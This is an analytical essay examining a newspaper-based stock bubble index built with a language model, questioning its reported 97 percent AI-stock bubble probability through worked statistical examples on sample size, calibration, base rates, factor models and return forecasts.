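The 22 episodes may have a milder version of this problem, because historians also learn about booms from newspapers. For example, when Campbell and colleagues write that modern commentators have called the railway mania one of the greatest bubbles in history, they cite a 2008 article in *The Economist*. Researchers who tested the newspaper's 1845 articles against that label would be using a label supported by the same newspaper's later opinion. This hardly matters for the railway mania, because prices show an enormous rise and fall.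 It would matter more for a small foreign market with few price records, where press accounts may be the main evidence of a bubble.

The presence of warnings isn't enough to define a bubble month either. Roush (2026), in *Business journalists and bubbles*, quotes Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times*, who reports that Grotteria and colleagues found bubble warnings in every month of the 170 years. The articles' implied chance of a major market collapse within six months never fell below 12 percent. If any warning counted, the whole period since 1843 would be one long bubble. Someone has to decide how much alarm is enough, and if that decision draws on the same articles as the index, the bubble dates will match the index too often.

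Atsiwo's method avoids this circularity because it defines bubbles by prices alone. But press coverage follows prices, so an index that only reflected recent price movements would agree fairly well with dates based on prices, and would add nothing to a chart of the market. To show that the articles contain information beyond recent price movements, researchers would need to compare periods in which prices had risen equally fast and check whether the articles still distinguished the bubbles from the other periods.

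### How much 22 cases can prove

The archive covers about 2,040 months. If the 22 bubbles lasted two years each and never overlapped, there would be 528 bubble months and 1,512 ordinary ones, which would allow almost 800,000 comparisons between a bubble month and an ordinary one. These provide much less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because the months within a bubble come from the same editors writing about the same boom. If the index is high in March 1999, a high reading in April adds very little evidence. The 94 percent for the dot-com bubble comes from a single episode, however many months it contains.

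A sample of 22 bubbles leaves the index's detection rate uncertain. Suppose the index was clearly above normal in 16 of them, or 73 percent. If the bubbles are treated as independent cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 50 to 89 percent. Wrongly treating the 73 percent as a result from 528 independent months would shrink the interval to between 69 and 77 percent.

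Twenty-two cases can be enough to show that an index is better than chance. An index with only a 50 percent chance of being above normal in each bubble would be above normal in 16 or more of the 22 about 2.6 percent of the time. But 22 cases are too few to measure precisely how reliable the index is, because an index that detects three in five bubbles could produce the same result as one that detects seven in eight.

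The list may contain fewer than 22 independent cases. The episodes come from only ten countries, so some booms may appear more than once. Before 2008, for example, cheap credit drove much of the rise in house prices in the United States, Britain, Spain and Ireland. If the list counts these countries separately, one period of anxious coverage in *The Economist* could count as several successes. The cases also span 170 years in which financial markets, banking rules and journalism changed, so a success in the 1840s may be weak evidence about technology shares in 2026.

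If researchers test the index by fitting a model to some months and checking it on others picked at random, almost every test month will have neighbors from the same bubble in the data used for fitting. The model will then appear to identify new bubbles, even though some data from those bubbles was used to fit it. Leaving out one whole bubble at a time, with a margin of months on each side, is a fairer test, but it produces only 22 results.

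Twenty-two cases are too few to support a figure as precise as 97 percent on their own. Even if the index had reached its September 2026 level on 22 separate occasions, and every one had turned out to be in a bubble, the true rate could still be as low as 87 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The actual evidence must be weaker, since the index missed some of the 22 bubbles and few of them can have produced readings as high as the dot-com peak. The rest of the precision has to come from the statistical model's assumptions.

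## How well press warnings separated bubbles from ordinary months

Grotteria and colleagues found that journalists greatly overstate the danger of a crash but still sound more worried during bubbles than at other times. Press coverage implied an average 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but the actual frequency was 5.7 percent, according to CFi.CN. When a bubble month was compared with an ordinary month, the index of press warnings was higher in the bubble month 74 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time for the dot-com boom, according to Techkoll.

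### How far the press overstates the danger

A period of 170 years has 340 half-years. If the 5.7 percent refers to a single market, it means about 19 crashes, or one every nine years. A rate of 20 percent would mean 68 crashes, or one every two and a half years. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since 19 crashes in 340 half-years suggest a true rate of about 3 to 9 percent.

The error grows over longer periods. If each half-year is independent, a 20 percent crash risk in each gives an 89 percent chance of at least one crash in five years, compared with 44 percent if the risk is 5.7 percent.

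Some of the overstatement may come from the language model. Journalists rarely state odds, so the model had to turn phrases like "this may end badly" into percentages. The lowest chance of a crash that the articles implied, 12 percent by Toby Nangle's account, is twice the actual frequency of crashes. Either *The Economist*'s coverage was worried in every month for 170 years or the model seldom gave low numbers. If the model added about the same amount to every article, the average would be too high, but the months with the most worried coverage would still stand out.

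A forecaster is well calibrated only if bubbles occur as often as it predicts at every level, for its 10 percent warnings as well as its 35 percent ones. The table shows 1,000 months of a hypothetical newspaper with the same two averages as the study.

| Crash risk implied by the articles | Months | Months followed by a crash | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| 25% | 300 | 21 | 7% |
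| 35% | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Average: 20% | Total: 1,000 | Total: 57 | 5.7% |

This newspaper is badly calibrated because its warnings are too strong at every level, but a crash is six times as likely after the months with its strongest warnings as after those with its weakest. A reader who knew this record could correct for the bias by reading 35 percent as 18 percent and 15 percent as 3 percent. A newspaper that printed "5.7 percent" every month would be well calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help readers tell which months were dangerous.

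Kim, Goetzmann and Shiller's work on crash stories suggests one reason for the overstatement. They argue that the financial press may act as a collective memory. After a large shock, reporters often compare it with past catastrophes, which makes the news seem graver and draws attention to a single story about what may come next. The fall of October 19, 1987, for example, was the largest one-day decline in the Dow Jones index since the crash of 1929. Reporters have much less reason to mention sharp falls that led to nothing, so the worst outcomes are far too common among the precedents readers see.

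Crash stories make readers more afraid, which may help explain why investors in the three economists' surveys also put the chance of a crash far above its historical frequency. Such stories distort the timing of the index as well as its level, because the press often draws historical comparisons after prices have already fallen. Part of the alarm the index measures therefore probably comes too late to help anyone sell near the top.

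### Fifteen correct comparisons out of twenty

Suppose the index was 30, 45, 50 and 60 in four bubble months and 10, 20, 35, 40 and 55 in five ordinary months. Comparing each bubble month with each ordinary month gives 20 pairs. The bubble month at 30 is higher than two of the ordinary months, the ones at 45 and 50 are each higher than four, and the one at 60 is higher than all five. The bubble month is therefore higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, or 75 percent, about the same as for the real index. For an index unrelated to bubbles, the figure would be about 50 percent.

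Statisticians call this measure the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of bubble months caught against the share of ordinary months wrongly flagged, for every possible alarm cutoff. The area under it equals the share of correct comparisons.

The number of correct comparisons depends only on the order of the readings. If a more alarmist newspaper had doubled all nine readings, or added 30 to each, 15 comparisons would still be correct, which is why the press can exaggerate so much and still rank the months fairly well.

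CFi.CN instead describes the 74 percent as the share of bubble periods in which the index picked up the signal. That can't mean 74 percent of the 22 bubbles, because 16 bubbles would be 73 percent and 17 would be 77 percent. It could mean 74 percent of bubble months, but Techkoll's description is more specific and also fits the dot-com figure. The difference matters because the share of bubbles caught leaves out false alarms, so an index that gave an alarm every month would score 100 percent.

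### How often an alarm would be right

An investor must decide whether a single reading is high enough to act on, rather than which of two months is the bubble month. In the nine-month example, an alarm at any reading above 42 would catch three of the four bubble months and wrongly flag one of the five ordinary months. Lowering the cutoff to 25 would catch all four but wrongly flag three ordinary months.

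The share of alarms that are right also depends on the base rate, or how common bubbles are. Suppose again that there were 528 bubble months and 1,512 ordinary ones. Suppose also that the readings in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. If 74 percent of comparisons are correct, the average reading in bubble months is about 0.9 standard deviations higher than in ordinary months. The table shows what would happen at three cutoffs.

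| Alarm when the reading is above | Bubble months caught | Ordinary months flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary average | 432 (82%) | 756 (50%) | 36% |
| 1 standard deviation above it | 245 (46%) | 240 (16%) | 51% |
| 2 standard deviations above it | 73 (14%) | 34 (2%) | 68% |

A randomly chosen month has a 26 percent chance of falling in a bubble. An alarm at the index's highest cutoff raises that chance to 68 percent, which fits the study's conclusion, quoted by Wilkins, that when warnings rise well above their own history "a bubble is much more likely". But that cutoff misses six out of seven bubble months. If bubbles were half as common, 30 percent of the alarms at the middle cutoff would be right, instead of 51 percent.

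The index would be much more useful if it always worked as well as it did for the dot-com boom. It would then get 94 percent of comparisons right, and under the same assumptions, the average bubble month would score 2.2 standard deviations above the average ordinary month. The highest cutoff would catch 58 percent of bubble months instead of 14 percent.

The dot-com figure may deserve extra weight because AI stocks resemble internet stocks more than they resemble Victorian railways or savings and loan associations. But it may also be the best of the index's 22 results, in which case it is partly luck. The overall 74 percent could also include some failures. If all 22 bubbles were equally long and the index averaged 90 percent on half of them, it would have averaged only 58 percent on the rest, which is not much better than chance. Whether to expect something like 94 percent or 58 percent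 for AI stocks depends on why the index succeeded where it did. The higher figure is more likely if the index works best for technology booms in large markets.

### Louder than what?

Grotteria's test is whether journalists are warning "louder than usual", and the result depends on which period counts as usual. Suppose the index read 10 in an ordinary month of the nineteenth century and 20 in a bubble month, and that by the late twentieth century the newspaper's writers had become gloomier and the readings were 25 and 35. Within each period, the bubble month has the higher reading. But if each bubble month is compared with each ordinary month across both periods, the bubble month is higher in only three of the four comparisons, because the nineteenth-century bubble reading of 20 is below the later ordinary reading of 25.

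An index that separates the months perfectly within each period would therefore score 75 percent over the whole archive. If *The Economist*'s tone did drift, the index could score above 74 percent when judged against a recent standard.

Drift could also make the index look better than it is. If more of the 22 bubbles fell in a gloomy period, the index would be high in those months even if writers hadn't noticed anything unusual. Researchers could check for both problems by comparing each bubble month only with ordinary months from the ten years before it. That comparison would also use only information available to readers at the time.

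### Soaring stocks that nobody called a bubble

Stolborg and Robin Greenwood, the Harvard economist who took up Fama's challenge, studied individual US stocks whose prices had soared and found what looks like too few warnings rather than too many. Press coverage increased as prices rose, but the articles rarely used the word "bubble", even as the stocks crashed. There were few real pessimists about these stocks, and most of the disagreement was between people who were very optimistic and people who were somewhat less so.

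The finding that journalists rarely warn about stocks that are about to crash seems to conflict with using press warnings to detect a bubble, but the two studies may have measured different things. Stolborg and Greenwood's result concerns the word "bubble", whereas Grotteria and colleagues' language model scored a wider range of language. An article that called a company's price impossible to justify and its buyers reckless would score high with the model even without the word "bubble".

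Even a rare word can carry information. Suppose "bubble" appears in 2 of every 1,000 articles about soaring stocks that go on rising and in 8 of every 1,000 about those that crash. The word is rare in both groups but four times as common in the second, so a reader with enough articles could use it to tell the groups apart.

The subject of the articles probably matters more. A reporter who covers one company writes about its products and profits, and may need its executives to return calls. A columnist at *The Economist* who writes about the whole market risks less by criticizing it. The same newspaper could publish too many warnings about the market and too few about any particular company. Both findings would then be right, and the index might help an investor decide how many shares to own but not which ones to sell.

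Professional investors don't necessarily supply the pessimism missing from press coverage. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that hedge funds bought technology stocks during the dot-com boom instead of betting against them. A fund manager who owns a stock but privately thinks it is overpriced has little reason to tell a reporter, so coverage that relies on such sources may sound confident until the price falls.

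The findings would conflict if the same scoring method, applied to articles about individual companies, also failed to distinguish the stocks that crashed from those that kept their gains. That would suggest journalists notice when investors across the whole market are excited but can't tell whether the excitement is justified. AI stocks fall somewhere between a single stock and the whole market, so the reading for September 2026 could depend a good deal on whether the articles behind it were mostly market commentary or mostly reports about the companies.

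### Whether articles add anything to prices

Campbell and colleagues found that the press followed the market during the railway mania. Ranking months only by how much shares had risen over the previous two years might therefore separate bubbles from ordinary months about as well as the index does.

Chen and colleagues start from existing methods and ask what stories can add to them. They use theory to limit which features of the stories they test, which helps because there are so few bubbles. A researcher who tests hundreds of phrases against 22 episodes will find some that match by luck. Starting with a few phrases, such as ones about reselling to later buyers, reduces that risk.

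The same measure that produced the 74 percent could show whether the newspaper index adds anything to past price rises. Suppose price rises alone gave 70 percent correct comparisons. If adding the index raised that to 80 percent on bubbles the researchers had held back for testing, the articles would contain information that prices did not. If the figure stayed at 70 percent, the index would only reflect that shares had gone up. The coverage of Grotteria and colleagues' study includes no such comparison for identifying bubbles.

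The best evidence that old newspapers can pass this kind of test comes from research on financial crises. *A thousand words tell more than just numbers* (Ristolainen, Roukka and Nyberg, 2022) combined article titles from newspapers around the world between 1870 and 2016 with the usual economic and financial indicators. The titles added substantial information about coming crises to what the indicators provided. Titles leave out most of what an article says, so a model that reads whole articles might find more.

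A financial crisis is different from a bubble, and many bubbles burst without causing one. But Ristolainen and colleagues found that the signal came from changes in specific types of narrative. If some kinds of worry in the press precede trouble and others are false alarms, how the bubble index weights its different scores could change the result considerably.

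## Why one model gave 97 percent and two gave about 40

The table compares the September 2026 readings from Grotteria and colleagues' three statistical models with those for the dot-com peak in 2000, the year the Nasdaq peaked in March.

| Model | September 2026 | Dot-com peak |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | 97% | 92% |
| First alternative | about 40% | not reported |
| Second alternative | about 40% | not reported |

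News coverage of the study names only the dynamic factor model and does not list the weights each model gives to the scores. The Intellectualist calls the other two "alternative statistical methods", so the models may differ in more than their weights.

The alternative models' missing readings for 2000 matter more than their missing names. If those models gave 35 percent at the dot-com peak, their 40 percent for AI stocks is as alarming as the 97 percent. If they gave 80 percent, their estimated odds of a bubble in 2026 are half those for 2000. Sputnik reports that all three readings are high by historical standards, and that several measures are close to or above their level at the dot-com peak. "Close to" suggests that at least one is below its dot-com level.

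Sputnik also reports that crashes followed whenever the index rose above 40 to 50 percent, but it is unclear what those percentages measure. If they are a model's probability of a bubble, 40 percent would be a serious warning. They could instead be the crash risk that the articles implied, which averaged 20 percent.

### How weights change a reading

Suppose that one month the scores for speculation and valuation worry are 3 standard deviations above normal, euphoria is 1 above normal, and official warnings are normal. The table shows three common ways to weight these scores. The example uses invented numbers and is not a guess about the study's own models.

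| Weights | Speculation | Valuation worry | Official warning | Euphoria | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.75 |
| Higher for scores that move together | 40% | 40% | 5% | 15% | 2.55 |
| Higher for scores that marked past bubbles | 15% | 20% | 50% | 15% | 1.20 |

The last reading is low because official warnings were the best sign of a bubble in this invented history, and regulators are now quiet. Fitting weights of this kind requires a list of past bubbles, and Atsiwo fits models this way. A dynamic factor model is closer to the second row, because its weights come from how the scores move together.

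### How a dynamic factor model works

When articles about speculation become more common, worries about valuations probably do too. A dynamic factor model attributes this shared movement to a factor that nobody observes directly, and treats the rest of each score's movement as noise. In its simplest form it has two equations:

score = loading × factor + noise

factor this month = persistence × factor last month + shock

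Each score has its own loading, which measures how strongly it responds to the factor. If valuation worry has a loading of 0.8, it rises by 0.8 on average when the factor rises by 1. Software finds the loadings, the persistence and the amounts of noise that best fit the whole history, then estimates the factor for each month. Scores with high loadings and little noise influence that estimate most. If two scores have the same loading but one's noise has twice the standard deviation, that score gets a quarter of the other's weight.

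The second equation makes the factor change gradually. Suppose the factor was 1.0 last month and persistence is 0.9, so the forecast for this month is 0.9. The new scores alone imply 3.0. If the model moves 30 percent of the way from the forecast to 3.0, its estimate is 0.9 + 0.3 × 2.1, or 1.53. If the scores keep implying 3.0, the estimates for the next two months are 1.86 and 2.07. One alarming issue of *The Economist* therefore has little effect, and a very high reading usually takes several months of alarm.

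The equations define the factor only as whatever makes the scores rise and fall together. That could be suspicion of a bubble, but it could also be general anxiety about markets, which also rises in banking panics and recessions. A standard version of the model also assumes that the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in another. But a single long article about reckless investors can raise several scores at once, so an editor's choice of subject may show up in the model as a change in the factor.

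The comparison with 2000 depends on which articles the researchers used to estimate the factor. For a past month, they could have used the whole archive or only the articles published by then. If they used the whole archive, the estimate for March 2000 draws partly on coverage of the crash that followed. If the data ended in September 2026, the estimate for that month could not draw on later coverage. Alarmed coverage from after the peak would probably have raised the 2000 reading, so using only earlier articles for both dates might put the reading for AI stocks even further above the one for 2000.

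### From a factor to a probability

A factor of 3 is not yet a probability. One common way to convert it is the logistic formula, in which F is the factor and p is the probability of a bubble:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bF))

The number a sets the probability when the factor is zero, and the slope b sets how fast the probability rises with the factor. Researchers can choose both by fitting the formula to months they have already labeled as bubble or ordinary. The toy example in the table uses a = −2.5 and two slopes.

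| Factor | Probability with a slope of 2 | Probability with a slope of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 38% | 14% |
| 2 | 82% | 25% |
| 3 | 97% | 40% |

The same articles and the same factor can produce either of the study's figures. Both columns also rank the months in the same order, so both versions would be right in the same share of comparisons between a bubble month and an ordinary month. The 74 percent reported for the real index therefore isn't enough to show which slope is better.

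Slopes between these two give very different answers. With a factor of 3, a slope of 1 gives 62 percent and a slope of 1.5 gives 88 percent. Researchers can't estimate the slope precisely from only 22 bubbles, and fitting this formula to so few cases tends to make the slope too steep.

The gap between 92 and 97 percent may also reflect only a small difference in the factor. In the toy example, with a slope of 2, a probability of 92 percent corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 and 97 percent to a factor of about 3. If the factor is measured in standard deviations, AI stocks exceeded the dot-com peak by about half a standard deviation, and the archive and the newer texts could easily differ that much in tone.

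Another approach assumes that the factor switches between a calm state and an alarmed state. Economists use such models to date recessions. The software calculates the probability that each month belongs to the alarmed state, without needing a list of past bubbles. Here, 97 percent would be the probability that the press was in its alarmed state, which is a weaker claim than a 97 percent chance of a bubble. For example, if 60 percent of alarmed months and 5 percent of calm months fall in bubbles, the probability of a bubble would be 0.97 × 60 + 0.03 × 5, or about 58 percent. The coverage doesn't make clear which approach Grotteria and colleagues used.

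### How much evidence 97 percent requires

The calculation below roughly checks the two figures by estimating how strong the evidence from the articles would have to be. It is an illustration and does not come from the study.

If bubbles are present in 10 percent of months, the odds of a bubble are 1 to 9 before anyone reads the articles. A probability of 97 percent means odds of about 32 to 1. For the articles to raise the odds that far, they must be about 291 times as likely to appear in a bubble month as in an ordinary one. A probability of 40 percent means odds of 2 to 3, and the articles need to be only 6 times as likely.

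The reading needed to provide that much evidence depends on how well the index separates bubble months from ordinary ones. If, as before, the readings in each kind of month follow a bell curve with the same spread, a reading of x is e^(dx − d²/2) times as likely in a bubble month as in an ordinary one. Here d is the average reading in bubble months, and both x and d are measured in standard deviations above the ordinary average. The value of d is again about 0.9 at the index's overall accuracy of 74 percent and about 2.2 at its dot-com accuracy of 94 percent. The table shows the readings required for the two probabilities at three base rates. The 26 percent base rate comes from assuming 22 bubbles of two years each.

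| Base rate | Probability of a bubble | How many times likelier in a bubble | Reading needed at 74% accuracy | Reading needed at 94% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 291 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 40% | 6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 26% | 97% | 93 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 26% | 40% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 97% | 32 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

With a base rate of 10 percent and the index's overall accuracy, a probability of 97 percent requires a reading 6.7 standard deviations above the average in ordinary months. Even in a bubble, only about one month in 270 million would have a reading that high. A probability of 40 percent requires a reading 2.4 standard deviations above that average, which about one bubble month in 15 would reach. If the index is as accurate for AI stocks as it was for internet stocks, 97 percent requires a reading 3.7 standard deviations above the average, which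 about one bubble month in 14 would reach. The 97 percent figure is therefore plausible only if the index works much better for technology booms than for bubbles in general, or if the dynamic factor model extracts much more from the articles than one would expect from the 74 percent figure.

Under the same assumptions, starting from a base rate of 10 percent, a reading of 3 would give a probability of 53 percent with the overall accuracy and 88 percent with the dot-com accuracy.

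A base rate of 10 percent may be too low for AI stocks, which had already soared. Grotteria and colleagues cite the rapid rise in AI shares and the heavy spending on data centers as reasons for concern, according to Techkoll. Greenwood and colleagues followed steep rises in US stock market history for two years, and about half ended badly. If the starting probability were therefore 50 percent, it would take weaker evidence to reach 97 percent. But a result of 40 percent would then mean that the articles had made a bubble slightly less likely, and that the index was at a level typical of an ordinary month. The articles could also be weaker evidence, because the index may distinguish bubbles from lasting booms less well than from quiet months.

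The bell curve also gives extreme readings too much weight, because it makes false alarms at the highest levels almost impossible. Suppose that one ordinary month in 20 is a scare, such as a war or a bank panic, in which the press sounds exactly as it does in a bubble. No reading can then be more than 20 times as likely in a bubble month as in an ordinary one. With a base rate of 10 percent, the probability of a bubble cannot exceed 69 percent, however alarming the articles are. For it to reach 97 percent, such scares could make up no more than one ordinary month in 291, or about six months in the whole 170 years. That seems too few, given how often the press warns of crashes that never come.

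### Counting the same alarm several times

A model can reach a high probability without any extreme reading if it combines several moderate ones. Suppose four measures each get 74 percent of comparisons right, and each reads 2 standard deviations above its average in ordinary months. One such reading is about four times as likely in a bubble month as in an ordinary month, so it raises the probability of a bubble from a base rate of 10 percent to 31 percent. If the four readings are independent, the second raises it to 65 percent, the third to 88 percent and the fourth to 97 percent.

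If the four measures all come from the same few articles expressing worry, the last three add almost nothing and the probability should stay near 31 percent. Two models using the same scores could therefore give probabilities as far apart as the study's if one treated the scores as separate evidence and the other treated them as repetition. Treating consecutive months as separate evidence would have the same effect.

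Four independent measures that each got 74 percent of comparisons right would together get about 90 percent right. The combined index gets only 74 percent, so its four measures probably overlap a good deal, or each is less accurate on its own. A dynamic factor model can allow for overlap by using one factor to explain all four scores, but it does so correctly only if its assumptions about the noise hold.

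### The case for leading with the highest figure

The coverage does not include the authors' reasons for reporting three models. Economists often report alternatives to show how far a result depends on the method. All three models indicate that the press was unusually alarmed, but they produce different estimates of how likely that makes a bubble.

There is some reason to give the dynamic factor model the most weight. It is the only one of the three with a published estimate for the dot-com peak, and it correctly indicated a bubble then, at 92 percent. It also uses the history of the scores, so a single odd month has less influence. Techkoll and The Intellectualist both call the other two models "alternative", which suggests that the dynamic factor model was the study's main one. If the researchers chose it before they saw the 2026 result, they couldn't have picked it for its high number.

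If the researchers chose the 97 percent figure after seeing the results of all three models, it is probably too high. Suppose three models are each right on average, with independent errors of typically 10 percentage points. The highest of the three estimates will be about 8 points too high on average, because choosing the highest favors estimates that err upward. Models that use the same articles share many errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

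The success in 2000 is also less impressive if the researchers used the dot-com bubble to fit the model. The coverage doesn't make clear whether they left out the years around 2000 when they calculated the 92 percent.

Sputnik calls the 97 percent the most pessimistic estimate, not a consensus among academics. The working paper is also more cautious than the figure. Wilkins quotes its statement that current indices "are at levels that historically have been associated with bubbles", which is true whether the probability is 40 or 97 percent. The summary of Grotteria and Othen's article for London Business School gives only the 97 percent.

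The cost of a mistake should affect what people do about a probability, not the probability itself. Missing a bubble could cost investors more than a false alarm, but that doesn't justify publishing the higher figure. An investor who believes the chance is 40 percent can still decide to sell some shares. If the published figure already includes a margin for safety, an investor who adds another will overreact.

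### Why the average is not obviously better

The simple average of 97, 40 and 40 is 59 percent. This average gives the three models equal weight and treats them as separate. If the two alternatives are close variants of each other, they should perhaps count as one, which would raise the average to about 69 percent.

Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities themselves, which gives more influence to probabilities near zero or 100 percent. That method gives 71 percent for the three models, or 82 percent if the two alternatives are counted as one. Reasonable ways of averaging can therefore give answers more than 20 percentage points apart.

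The right answer may lie outside the range of the models' figures. Suppose two models use independent evidence, and each raises a base rate of 10 percent to 40 percent. Each model's evidence is then 6 times as likely in a bubble as outside one, so the combined evidence is 36 times as likely, which raises the probability to 80 percent. Grotteria and colleagues' three models all use scores from the same articles, so their evidence must overlap heavily. But if each model uses some information that the others lack, an average would understate the probability of a bubble.

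An average can also carry over one model's mistake. If the dynamic factor model counts the same warning sign several times, its 97 percent should be lowered before averaging. The alternatives' 40 percent may instead be too low, if they give heavy weight to scores that are of little use for judging technology booms. Nobody can tell from the three figures alone which correction is needed.

Averaging works best when researchers can test each model on cases it has not seen. Atsiwo uses ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of many models, and evaluates the results with k-fold cross-validation. This method divides the data into parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the others. Grotteria and colleagues could leave out one whole bubble at a time and give more weight to the models whose probabilities best matched the omitted bubbles. With only 22 bubbles, even those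 weights would be rough.

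## What followed high readings in later stock returns

Later share prices offer a way to test the bubble index, since nobody can look up whether a bubble existed in a given month. Grotteria and colleagues compared the index with later returns on the Nasdaq, a US share index dominated by technology companies. High readings came before lower returns over the next 12 to 24 months, according to Techkoll. The bubble index also reduced the error in 12-month forecasts by 11 percent, CFi.CN reports.

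Returns after a high reading could be lower than usual and still positive. If the Nasdaq gained 12 percent in a typical year and 4 percent in the year after a high reading, the finding would hold, but an investor who had moved into cash at 4 percent interest would have done no better than one who stayed in stocks. News accounts of the study don't give the average return after high readings, the regression's coefficients or the benchmark forecast that the index improved on. It is also unclear whether the 11 percent comes from an out-of-sample test, meaning one on data the researchers did not use to fit the model.

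The return test must cover a much shorter period than the rest of the study because the Nasdaq dates only from 1971. This excludes the railway mania and the crash of 1929. If the archive ends in 2013, the test can use only about 43 of its 170 years.

### What an 11 percent smaller error means

A simple regression for this kind of forecast looks like this:

return over the next 12 months = a + b × index reading + error

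Software finds the a and b that minimize the squared errors. If b is negative, high readings tend to come before low returns. The usual benchmark forecast is the average past return, regardless of the index.

The 11 percent fall in forecast error could refer to the average squared error or to its square root, a common measure of the typical error. If it refers to the square root, the average squared error fell by about 21 percent, since 1 − 0.89² ≈ 0.21. If it refers to the average squared error, the typical error fell by only about 6 percent.

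The table shows what each meaning would imply for an index with an average return of 10 percent a year and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. It assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the errors follow a bell curve. The share of squared error removed is then the square of the correlation between readings and returns, so the correlation is −0.46 or −0.33, depending on the meaning. Each one-standard-deviation rise in the reading lowers the forecast return by about 11 or 8 percentage points.

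| What fell by 11 percent | Squared error removed | Typical error afterward | Forecast after a reading 2 standard deviations above average | Chance of a gain anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 21% | 22.3 points | −13% | 28% |
| Squared error | 11% | 23.6 points | −7% | 39% |

Under either meaning, the signal would be strong enough to interest an investor but would still often be wrong. It would also be surprisingly strong for a one-year forecast, since valuations had no correlation with one-year returns in The Economist's comparison. Either press warnings contain information about the near future that valuations lack, or they look predictive by chance because the Nasdaq's history is short.

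### How many separate years the test contains

A researcher can calculate a 12-month return starting in almost every one of the 516 months in a 43-year period. But the return from January 1999 to January 2000 shares 11 of its 12 months with the return from February 1999 to February 2000, so if the first is very high, the second almost certainly will be too. The period contains only 43 separate 12-month returns, or 21 separate 24-month returns.

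Ignoring this overlap makes a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose the index removes 11 percent of the squared error. If all 516 months counted as independent, the estimate of b would be about 8 times its standard error, which would practically rule out chance. With 43 independent years, it would be about 2.2 times, barely above the usual threshold of 2. Economists have standard corrections for overlapping returns, and Grotteria and colleagues may well have used one, but no correction can add more years of data.

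### How much the dot-com crash could explain

The Nasdaq had fallen 77 percent by 2002, and about $5 trillion of market value disappeared, according to the Russian site Lifehacker. A regression that squares its errors gives very heavy weight to a fall that large.

Suppose a technology index returned 15 percent on average in 40 ordinary years, with a standard deviation of 21 points, and lost 30 percent in each of three years after a bubble. Suppose also that a newspaper index was high at the start of those three years and flat in the other 40. Using the newspaper index to predict returns would reduce the squared error by 24 percent and the typical error by 13 percent. Both reductions are larger than the study's 11 percent, whichever error that figure refers to, even though the newspaper index would have been useless in 40 of the 43 years.

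Running the regression again without the years around 2000 would show whether the finding depends on them. If high readings still came before low returns, the finding would be much stronger. The coverage of the study mentions no such test.

An out-of-sample test would be of limited help. In a typical design, researchers fit the regression to the data up to, say, 1985, forecast the next year's return, add that year to the data and repeat. The forecast made in early 2000 could then use only data from before the crash. If the press had been warning of a bubble since the mid-1990s, the most recent data would have linked warnings with large gains, and the model might have forecast more gains just before the crash. It could have reflected a link between warnings and later losses only after the crash, which would leave perhaps one more large fall, in 2008, to test it on.

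Any hindsight in the language model's scores would distort this result the most, because the regression depends more on the few months before the crash than on any others.

Chen and colleagues found that adding news narratives improved their out-of-sample predictions, which provides some independent support for using text. But they were predicting measures of bubbles, and a model that predicts those better doesn't necessarily predict returns better.

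### Crashes are easier to predict than average returns

Greenwood's finding that about half of steep price rises ended badly comes from *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017). The paper found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices made a crash much more likely but did not predict unusually low returns on average. If, for example, half of the industries that soar go on to lose 40 percent and the other half gain 60 percent, the average return is 10 percent, even though the risk of a crash is one in two.

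If the newspaper index only reflected steep price rises, we would expect high readings to come before more crashes, but not necessarily before lower average returns. The lower Nasdaq returns therefore suggest that journalists noticed something besides the rise. Greenwood and colleagues found that some features of a rise, such as volatility and how many new shares companies issued, helped forecast both crashes and returns, and a financial weekly would probably have written about those. The other explanation is again that the Nasdaq's history contains one exceptionally large bubble.

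Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler are more pessimistic about prediction. In their two centuries of US data, booms predicted volatility but did not reliably predict crashes. Their strict definition of a bubble may explain some of the disagreement with Greenwood's group. A market that triples and then falls by 40 percent has crashed by most people's standards, but it is still 80 percent above where it started.

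### Two other measures built from newspapers

Quinn, Turner and Walker (2025), three economic historians at Queen's University Belfast, built an index that resembles the bubble index but doesn't need a language model. For *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019*, they searched 1.2 million business articles in *The Times* for "bubble", "mania" and words beginning with "speculat", "gambl" or "overtrad". An article gets one point for each of these five terms it contains, however often the term appears. Each month's reading is its total points divided by the number of words in the business section, multiplied by 10,000. A month with 30 points and 200,000 words therefore has a reading of 1.5.

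Banking crises became significantly more likely after several years of high speculation. The index had usually risen a good deal over the five years before a crisis and was already falling when it began. Increases in the index also preceded higher rates of bank failure and larger swings in bank share prices. Quinn and colleagues do not claim that speculation caused the crises. Britain had little speculation and no banking crisis between about 1890 and the 1960s. For much of that time the government pressed banks to hold its debt, which left them less to lend to speculators and could explain both the low speculation and the absence of crises.

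For share returns, the Belfast index shows the opposite of the Nasdaq result. Long-term returns were higher after months when speculation was in its top quarter than after months when it was in its bottom quarter. Returns over the previous five years differed even more, with shares gaining 27 percent on average before a high-speculation month and 8 percent before a low-speculation one.

The two findings can both be right. The Belfast index changes slowly, with long periods of high and low speculation, and the low ones include both world wars. Suppose that in a low-speculation era, a reading of 1 is followed by a 10 percent return and a reading of 2 by a 5 percent return, while in a high-speculation era, a 4 is followed by 30 percent and a 5 by 25 percent. The higher reading comes before the lower return within each era, but high readings come before high returns when the eras are combined,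 because the eras differ in many other ways. Grotteria and colleagues' Nasdaq test covers a few decades rather than two centuries and looks one or two years ahead, so differences between eras should matter less.

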